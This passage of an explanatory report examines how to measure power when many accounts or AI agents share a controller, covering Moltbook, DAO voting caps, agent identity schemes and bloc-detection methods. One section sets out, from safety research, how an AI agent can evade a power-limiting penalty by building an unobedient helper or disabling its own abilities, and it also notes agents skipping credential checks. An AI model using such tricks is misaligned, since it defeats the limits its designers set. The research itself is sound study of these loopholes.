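sum of w(a) over all AI agents ≤ τ × sum of w(a) over all participants,

where τ is a fraction that the organisation chooses. According to Xia and colleagues, no DAO enforces such a cap, and enforcing it would require a way to count AI voters as distinct entities.

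That is only partly right. If votes are proportional to tokens, splitting an agent's tokens among new accounts leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so the enforcer needs to know which accounts belong to AI agents but not how many agents there are. The enforcer does need to count agents under other voting rules, such as quadratic voting. There, an account's votes equal the square root of the tokens it spends, so an agent gains votes by splitting its tokens among accounts, just as owners of computing power would gain by splitting under square-root rewards.

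Labelling agents as AI or human is difficult, and mistakes can hide a breach of a cap on AI voting power. If AI agents are limited to 20 per cent of the votes but hold 300 out of 1,000, the organisation is over the cap. But if agents with 100 of those votes pass as human, the recorded AI total is 200, or 20 per cent, and the organisation appears to comply.

### The 1.5 million agents of Moltbook

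Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents can post, comment and vote there, and they earn karma, a score based on other agents' approval. Within days, the site reported 1.5 million registered agents.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, gave the first evidence of how many people were behind Moltbook's agents. On 31 January, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database, which listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site had no limit on how fast someone could register agents, so a simple program could have created millions. It also had no way to check that an agent was an AI system rather than a person with a script. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

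The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats the ratio as a sign of heavy centralisation, and Reid and colleagues cite it as some evidence of identity fabrication. The ratio does show that the number of accounts was useless as a count of independent participants. It also shows that an owner could easily have given a post dozens of votes, but not that owners did this.

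The figure of 88 is an average, so it would be the same whether every owner had 88 agents or one owner had 1,483,001 and everybody else had one. The average may also include agents without an owner, because each agent's record contained a token for claiming ownership, which suggests that agents were registered before they were claimed. An owner account also isn't a verified person, so one person could have had several.

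Most of the registered agents were also inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the site's posts and comments up to 6 October and finds that about 185,000 agents, some 12 per cent of those registered, had ever written anything. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90 per cent. Accounts that write nothing can still vote, but these data do not show how many did.

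The timing of comments provides direct evidence of coordination. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied 55,932 agents over the first two weeks and found that four accounts, coordinating to within a second, had written 32 per cent of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the site intervened. An observer who looked only for owners with hundreds of agents could have missed these accounts, although they were the clearest case of concentrated activity.

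Li also tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an unprompted agent should post at a steady rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, then classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

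A 44-hour shutdown gave some support to this method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and irregular posters were much more common among the first to return than among all posters. But the timing groups were not associated with promotional language or with the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts, which Li had expected to be further signs of human influence. Li takes this to mean that these measures capture different kinds of influence, but it leaves the shutdown as the main check on the method.

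Even a perfect version of this test would not show how many controllers are behind the agents. One person can set up a hundred agents that post every four hours without further prompting, and all of them would look autonomous.

### A power penalty that misses the helper

On Moltbook, it was hard to find out who owned the accounts. A measure can also miss a known second agent if its definition covers only the first. This happened with attainable utility preservation, a method for discouraging an AI system from gaining power as a side effect of its task.

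Alex Turner, the AI researcher who developed the method with colleagues, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021). Designers give the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and subtract a penalty for changing its ability to achieve other things. To calculate the penalty, they choose a set of other reward functions, which assign points to outcomes. Let Q_R(s, a) be the reward of type R that the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best to maximise R. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

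penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all R in the set, of |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|.

An agent that acquires money or weapons becomes better able to achieve many goals, so its penalty rises even if nobody thought to forbid them. But Q_R measures only what this agent could achieve by its own future actions.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent can evade a penalty based on its power by building a helper. In his examples, set in a small grid, the agent earns 1 point the first time any robot steps on a blue button, and each turn of delay reduces the value of that point by a constant factor. A red button serves only to measure power. The penalty depends on how soon the agent could get a robot onto the red button, and the agent starts eight steps away from it.

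One version of the penalty counts only gains in the agent's ability over what it would have had if it had done nothing from the start. The short corridor to the blue button passes within eight steps of the red button, so walking along it would trigger the penalty. If the penalty is heavy, the agent's best option is a detour of 28 turns.

Suppose the agent now builds a second robot from parts lying nearby. This helper takes the short corridor and reaches the blue button in nine turns. If building it took five turns and each turn of delay reduces the reward by 5 per cent, the agent's point is worth 0.95^14, or 0.49, compared with 0.95^28, or 0.24, for the detour. The helper passes within one move of the red button, but the agent itself is still eight steps away, so the penalty is zero.

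The trick works only if the helper ignores orders. If it obeyed, the agent could get the red button pressed by shouting an instruction, and the helper's position would count as part of the agent's ability. So the agent fixes the helper's program in advance and gives up command over it. This differs from splitting votes, where the controller keeps directing all its accounts. An enforcer who counted only the identities that take orders from an actor would miss such a helper.

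Before adding the helper's abilities to the agent's, the designer would have to define a helper. Armstrong notes that the robot could be a brainless machine that only goes straight, or even a rolling boulder. It makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried to reach the red button.

How much a helper can do depends on the form of the penalty.

| What the penalty measures | Effect of building a helper |
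|---|---|
| Change in the agent's ability, compared with doing nothing for one turn | The agent builds the helper without penalty and then does nothing, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does |
| Gains since the start, compared with never having acted | The helper can become powerful but must not press the red button |
| Losses since the start, compared with never having acted | The penalty still works, because the agent must keep its own ability or a helper that obeys it |
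| Both gains and losses since the start | The helper has to respect both limits, which is harder but possible in some cases |

The agent can evade the penalty without a helper by disabling its own ability to turn. It can then walk down the short corridor itself, because a robot that cannot turn is no closer to pressing the red button. More generally, Armstrong argues that if a penalty is defined by an agent's possible future actions, the agent can evade it by restricting those actions.

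Turner accepted that an agent could make the formal measure stop tracking its real power, and called this the main open problem for such penalties. One existing idea was to look further ahead by calculating what would happen if the agent followed some fixed policy for several turns. Armstrong answered that the agent could program the helper to preserve the agent's measured ability while the agent followed that policy, and to act freely otherwise. This workaround fails if the fixed policy is to do nothing, because the agent really is doing nothing and the helper cannot tell the calculation from reality.

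Turner's own fix was to use the agent's task as the only reward in the penalty. He reasoned that any useful gain in power would make the agent better at its task, so it should show up in the penalty.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a construction that also defeats this version. The agent builds a helper that is slightly worse at the task than the agent. Suppose the agent could reach the blue button in nine turns and the helper needs ten. The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability, and switching the helper on doesn't improve on the best result the agent could already achieve, so it isn't penalised. The agent then does nothing, which is never penalised, and the helper presses the button.

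The same commenter considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but warned that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from getting good at its task. The penalty does not distinguish helpers from humans. The commenter thought a robust measure would need some account of responsibility, like the rules that decide whether parents must pay for a vase their child has broken. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and pointing to evidence that simple penalties also work in complex environments.

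Armstrong's examples are small and hand-built. They prove that the definition has a loophole, but not that a trained system would find it. If the penalty included many reward functions, a helper would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage this, because he found solutions for the simple cases himself.

### Tying agents to someone who answers for them

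Armstrong's helper has no recorded owner. Several identity schemes from 2025 and 2026 would require every agent to have one, which would at least show who is responsible for each agent.

The most detailed is BAID, from Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*. They start from a weakness of ordinary cryptographic keys. A valid signature proves that somebody has the key, but it doesn't show who is operating the agent or which program is running. BAID adds three checks:

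- The agent verifies its operator by a biometric test, such as a fingerprint, before it will act.
- The owner passes an identity check and registers the agent on a blockchain. A cryptographic method lets the owner prove facts such as "not under sanctions" without publishing a name.
- The agent proves that the program it is running matches the registered one, without revealing the program's private data.

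Anyone can look up an agent's registered owner. An enforcer could use these records to add up the power of all agents with the same owner, as long as nobody can register as an owner twice. To prevent duplicate registration, Reid and colleagues recommend proof of personhood, with at most one root credential per human. Their recommendation is compatible with Xia and colleagues' objection, because the credential belongs to the owner and certifies nothing about the agent.

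*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines BAID with a version of the EigenTrust reputation score that rates agents separately for each subject. It simulates groups of agents that behave well in one subject so that they can cheat in another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a scheme to deal with an owner who registers an agent, earns a good reputation and then secretly switches to another model. The scheme records a fingerprint of the model, checks whether the agent's behaviour still matches it, and ties each agent to a responsible human for a limited time. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can copy models and register valid identifiers at negligible cost.

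These schemes are far from general use. Xia and colleagues examined 13 proposed standards for AI or agents on the Ethereum blockchain, and only two were final. They also describe a test in which agents that were supposed to check each other's credentials occasionally agreed to skip the check. Reid and colleagues think the technical standards for credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body exists to issue the credentials. They compare this with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. Until agents have a similar service, many will have no verifiable identity, because people who run their own agents can decline to take part. A platform could refuse to admit unregistered agents, but it couldn't stop them from operating elsewhere.

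An agent's registered owner also does not always control it. The investor who recruited seven people to hold shares could have each of them register an agent, so that every agent had a legally responsible owner but all seven followed the investor's instructions. If an agent replicates without authorisation, the record might still name its original owner, who no longer controls it. The schemes establish who has to answer for an agent's actions, which is useful after something has gone wrong, but limiting power requires knowing who decides what the agent does.

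### Different owners, same model

Agents may also act together even when their owners have never met. If thousands of people use the same model, its tendencies can influence all their decisions in the same direction, and no register of owners would show this.

Moltbook gives some evidence of such common habits. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that when the site changed its instructions to agents, their posting volume, comment rates and upvote rates shifted, sometimes overnight. Their similar self-descriptions, flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, and the study attributes these to the underlying models. So agents with different owners had two common influences, the model and the site's instructions. However, sharing a vocabulary is much less than sharing a strategy, and the same study found that votes on the site carried little information.

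The effect could matter more in organisations where members let agents vote for them. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which language-model agents voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, and their votes mostly matched the actual results. Average turnout in DAOs is 6.3 per cent, so agents that always vote could decide many proposals. Xia and colleagues warn that the results might then reflect the preferences of a few model operators.

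Even a partial tendency can have a large effect. Suppose that in the earlier body, with eleven members holding one vote each and a quota of six, eight members who don't know each other use agents that run the same model. On each proposal the model leans towards yes or no, and each agent follows that lean with probability 0.9, independently of the others. At least six of the eight then follow the lean in 96 per cent of votes, which settles the result whatever the other three members do. If the eight voted by tossing coins, six or more would vote the same way only 29 per cent of the time.

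An enforcer with perfect records would find eleven members with eleven different owners, each member with a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/11. Model fingerprints, as in the scheme by Ramil and colleagues, could reveal that eight of the agents share a model, but even slight retraining gives a copy a different fingerprint. Reid and colleagues say that nobody can observe how far agents that meet on the open internet rely on the same models.

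Merging all users of a model into one player would often be wrong too. The 0.9 in the example is an assumption, and it would be much lower if the owners gave their agents detailed, conflicting instructions. Ann and Ben could use the same model to bid against each other in an auction, and each agent might serve its owner faithfully.

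## Can power be measured per controller instead of per identity?

Merging a known bloc into one player corrected the voting indices. An enforcer who knows who controls each identity can correct other measures the same way, by merging the identities that share a controller.

Counting identities instead of controllers can greatly understate market concentration. Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market. A firm with 40 per cent of sales adds 40², or 1,600 points. If its owner reports it as ten firms with 4 per cent each, they add 10 × 4², or 160 points.

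Suppose the rest of the market is six independent firms with 10 per cent each, which add 600 points to the index. The index is then 2,200 if the large firm appears under one name and 760 if it appears under ten. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the split would hide the high concentration. Counting by controller brings the index back to 2,200.

Partial grouping restores much less. Two firms with shares a and b add a² + b² to the index when counted separately and (a + b)² when counted together, a difference of 2ab. If the authority links five of the ten names, the large firm's contribution rises only from 160 to 480, and even with nine it reaches only 1,312. Wrong links make the index too high, and joining two of the independent firms would add 200 points.

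### Legal rules for counting several owners as one

Company, securities and competition law all have rules for treating separate people or companies as one.

| Rule | What counts together | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| UK register of people with significant control (beneficial ownership) | Shares that a nominee holds for the real owner; the stakes of people who have agreed to use their rights jointly | More than 25% of shares or votes, power to appoint or remove most of the board, or other significant influence or control |
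| US shareholder disclosure, section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act | The shares of people who act together in acquiring, holding, voting or selling them | More than 5% of a class of voting shares |
| US position limits for commodity futures | Accounts that a trader controls or owns at least 10% of; accounts of people who trade under an express or implied agreement | A maximum position that depends on the commodity |
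| EU Merger Regulation | Companies over which one owner can exercise "decisive influence" | No fixed percentage |

Rules like these would catch the investor who spread 40 per cent of a company over ten accounts only if somebody discovered and proved the connection between the accounts.

The UK register relied on companies to report their own owners. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 registered owners under the age of two. It also found five people who together controlled over 6,000 companies, which suggests that the five were standing in for others. Companies House, which runs the register, had no general power to query suspicious filings until 2024. The threshold of more than 25 per cent also leaves a gap, because four people with exactly 25 per cent each don't meet it unless there is evidence of an agreement or some other form of control.

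Commodity regulators faced a clear case of splitting in 1977. The limit on soybean futures was 3 million bushels per trader, but members of the Hunt family in Texas together held more than 20 million through separate accounts. A federal appeals court agreed with the regulators that the family members had acted together, but it did not rule until 1979, long after the trades.

It is harder to prove that investors are acting as a group when they have their own money and their own reasons to cooperate. In 2008 a US judge found that two hedge funds, TCI and 3G, had worked together on the railway company CSX for about ten months before disclosing it. He refused to cancel their votes, and their candidates won four seats on the board. In 2011 an appeals court sent back the question of whether the funds had formed a group, because the judge had not made specific findings about the shares they owned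 outright.

Merger law can miss influence even when the owner is known. The European Commission blocked Ryanair's takeover of its rival Aer Lingus in 2007, but Ryanair kept a stake that grew to nearly 30 per cent. The Commission could not order a sale, because the stake did not give Ryanair decisive influence. The UK authorities applied a lower standard, "material influence", and in 2013 ordered Ryanair to cut its stake to 5 per cent.

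The courts in these cases could demand e-mails, bank records and testimony, but the operator of an online platform usually has only the accounts' behaviour as evidence.

### Linking accounts by how they vote

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, propose a measure for blockchain organisations called voting-bloc entropy. It first puts voters with the same interests across a set of proposals into blocs, then measures how evenly the blocs share the voting tokens. In the simplest version, the value is

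−log₂(tokens held by the largest bloc / all tokens).

A higher value means power is more spread out. In the earlier example of a body with eleven single votes, calculating by account gives log₂ 11, or 3.46. If one controller has eight of the accounts and the other three vote independently, the largest bloc has 8/11 of the votes and the value drops to 0.46.

Austgen and colleagues prove that an owner cannot change this value by dividing tokens among new accounts. The proof assumes that all of the owner's accounts have the same interests and so fall into the same bloc. The measure also puts bribed voters in the briber's bloc, a link that a register of owners would not show. But nobody can observe interests directly, and the theorem gives no guarantee when the blocs are estimated.

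*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the blocs from voting records. The method was tested on Uniswap, an organisation that holds a preliminary vote to build consensus before its binding one. As expected, entropy was lower in the binding votes, at 0.66 against 0.78. That corresponds to a typical largest bloc of about 63 per cent of the tokens, up from 58. The test shows that the method detects agreement, but not that it detects common control, since a discussion that brings people to agree also lowers the entropy.

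They then applied the method to 34 organisations, using a standard algorithm to sort voters into three groups over ten proposals at a time. The largest group always has at least a third of the tokens, so the value cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58. An organisation of ten thousand equal, independent members would therefore appear to contain a large bloc.

Members who never vote also form a bloc. Suppose they hold 60 per cent of the tokens, and thirty other accounts together hold 30 per cent. The non-voters are then the largest bloc, so the value is 0.74 whether the thirty accounts have one owner or thirty. Yet a single owner would cast three quarters of all the votes. Austgen and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on every bloc would reveal more.

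An owner who knows the method can also evade it. If the method groups two accounts only when they have voted the same way every time, an owner can separate eight accounts by using three unimportant proposals, because three yes-or-no votes have eight possible patterns. The accounts can then vote together whenever the result matters. A looser rule would be harder to evade but would group more accounts that have different owners.

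Vote-buying could leave even less evidence. Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a "Dark DAO", which uses secure hardware to let token holders sell their votes in secret. It pays them only if they vote as directed. Like the people the investor recruited to hold shares, the sellers would pass every identity check.

### Grouping by content

Some methods group what accounts produce instead of the accounts. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) considers a news feed that an attacker floods with variations of one message. Its method, clone-robust weighting, makes similar posts share their visibility.

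The designer first chooses how to measure the distance between posts. The simplest version then takes each distance up to a limit α and links all posts that are at least that close. Posts that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other posts form a class. Each class gets an equal share of the visibility, which is split among its posts. A post's final weight is its average share over all distances up to α.

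Suppose a feed has three unrelated posts and an attacker adds nine exact copies of one of them. If every post had equal weight, the attacker's message would get ten twelfths of the visibility. Under this method, it still gets one third.

For inexact copies, Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on how many there are. If every variant is within distance ρ of the original post and the feed started with n posts, the campaign's share is at most

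(the share that posts within α of the original had before the attack) + 2n²ρ/α.

This limit is often too loose to be useful. In the paper's example, an attacker adds 20 variants to a feed of 26 posts, with ρ = 0.05α. The second term is then 67.6, although no share can exceed 1. The simulation is more encouraging, since the campaign's share falls from almost half of the feed to about what a few independent posts would get.

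The method doesn't use records of who owns each post, so mistakes in such records can't affect it, but it can still be unfair. In the simulated feed, six similar posts from independent users also lose visibility. Berriaud and colleagues accept that this is unavoidable if the chosen distance cannot distinguish a campaign from genuine agreement. An attacker can also escape the limit by making the messages less alike.

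*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies grouping to payments for AI training data. If a buyer pays sellers by their Shapley values, a seller can gain by dividing a dataset among several accounts. The paper's mechanism clusters data items that appear to have the same origin, calculates a value for each cluster, and divides that value among the accounts in it.

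When the grouping is right, the guarantee is exact. A seller gains nothing from false names if they leave the clusters and their contents unchanged, and if the seller's accounts together get the same share of each cluster as before. When it is wrong, the gain is at most

A + L + D + 2Kη.

Here A is the value gained by taking a larger share within clusters, L is the value of clusters the mechanism fails to connect to the seller's original data, and D is the change in the value of the clusters it does connect. K is the number of clusters after the manipulation, and η is the largest error in estimating a cluster's value. The limit does not cover manipulations that merge several of the seller's original clusters.

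In a simulated market with eight sellers, the manipulator's total payment depended heavily on the quality of the evidence. The table shows this payment as a multiple of its honest payment.

| Manipulation | No grouping | Grouping by similarity | Grouping by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Copy data across accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

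Similarity between accounts reveals copies, but it does not expose a seller who puts different items in different accounts. The investor with ten accounts divides shares the same way, and detecting this requires knowing who owns the accounts.

False merges did more harm than missed links in these experiments. With 40 per cent false merges, the manipulator collected 2.46 times its honest payment, more than it collected with no grouping. Missed links alone raised the payment to only 1.13 times the honest level. False merges raised the payment because the mechanism divided each cluster's value equally among the names in it. If the mechanism wrongly joins a manipulator with one honest seller, each gets half, but if the manipulator uses three names, it gets three quarters. Dividing by the number of distinct items instead removed more than half of this effect.

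### When the same reports fit one source or many

Better similarity measures cannot solve the whole problem. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* for systems that combine reports from several AI agents. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question beyond the earlier reports. Formally, this means I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the unknown fact, R is the earlier reports, Z is the new report, and I measures how much Z reveals about Θ given R.

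Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and a report on it is right with probability 0.7. Two reports both answer yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is still 0.7. If the two are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845.

The reports look identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy must give the same answer in each. It therefore can't both ignore every copy and give independent confirmation its proper weight. Even the best compromise, 0.772, is wrong by about 0.072 in each case.

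The theorem is about beliefs, but the same difficulty arises in counting owners. Burnat and Davidson note that two accounts with identical data look the same whether they have one owner or two.

Reports from one source can also look different. In one of Bara's experiments, a language model wrote reports estimating a fictional company's revenue from short memos. Each group of four reports was based on either one memo or four. Bara replaced the written explanations with similar or dissimilar text, without changing the estimates, and had a program infer the number of sources from the text. Changing the wording moved the inferred number by 1.43 on average, while going from one memo to four moved it by only 0.04. In the cases designed to mislead the program, it wrongly joined or wrongly separated at least 85 per cent of the relevant pairs at every setting. The experiment was a stress test of one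 grouping method, so ordinary error rates could be much lower.

Records of where each report came from help considerably but are not enough. When Bara treated 32 reports on one memo as independent, ranges meant to contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time did so only 26 per cent of the time. Taking the shared memo into account raised this to at least 85 per cent, and also correcting for the model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes raised it to about 95 per cent. People can also falsify such records, and two sources that look separate may depend on a third that nobody recorded.

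### Missed links and false links

An enforcer who tests every pair of accounts for a common owner will make many false links even with an accurate test, because there are so many pairs. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts and one investor owns ten of them, while the rest all have different owners. Only 45 of the 499,500 pairs have a common owner. A test that wrongly links one in a thousand unrelated pairs would produce about 500 false links, about eleven times the number of real ones.

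The errors get worse if the enforcer also groups accounts through chains of links, putting A and C together because both are linked to B. At a false-link rate of two in a thousand, each account has about two false links on average. If those errors are random, a standard result on random networks implies that about 80 per cent of accounts end up in one group. Burnat and Davidson found that such chains could join nearly all sellers when their similarity threshold was too loose.

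Rivals could also cause false links on purpose. If a platform groups accounts that vote alike and caps each group's voting power, an attacker can copy an honest member's votes until the platform groups their accounts together. The honest member might then lose voting rights because of the attacker's holdings.

Missed links do less damage if the enforcer needs to find only part of a group. In the eleven-vote example, linking two accounts was enough to prove a breach of the 10 per cent cap, whereas the market index required linking nearly all ten names. A sensible enforcer would therefore use behaviour to choose whom to investigate and require stronger evidence before removing votes. The US commodity rules already allow further evidence to be considered, because a part-owner can have an account counted separately by showing that somebody else controls its trading independently.

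### Limiting the total

Limiting the total power held by a whole class of actors avoids the need to work out which identities share a controller. US law requires citizens to hold at least 75 per cent of the votes in a US airline. Foreign investors can split the other 25 per cent among any number of accounts without increasing their total. To get around the limit, they would have to pass as US citizens or use citizens as proxies. The proposed cap on AI agents' combined voting power would work the same way.

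However, such a limit restricts everyone in the class, including those with very little power, and it does not stop one controller from taking the whole allowance. Suppose AI agents may hold 20 of 100 votes, one controller has all 20, and 80 independent people have one vote each. With a quota of 51, the controller is pivotal whenever between 31 and 50 of the others vote yes, which happens about 97 per cent of the time if they vote by tossing coins. The controller's Shapley–Shubik index is 20/81, or about 25 per cent. The limit prevents the agents from forming a majority alone, but one controller could still have a great deal of influence.

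Whether either approach is practical depends on who runs the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for AI agents. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can record which copies it starts and limit their total resources directly. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, the rules could require each organisation to declare its agents, but the platform would need a way to check these declarations. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so nobody can group them all or limit their total resources.
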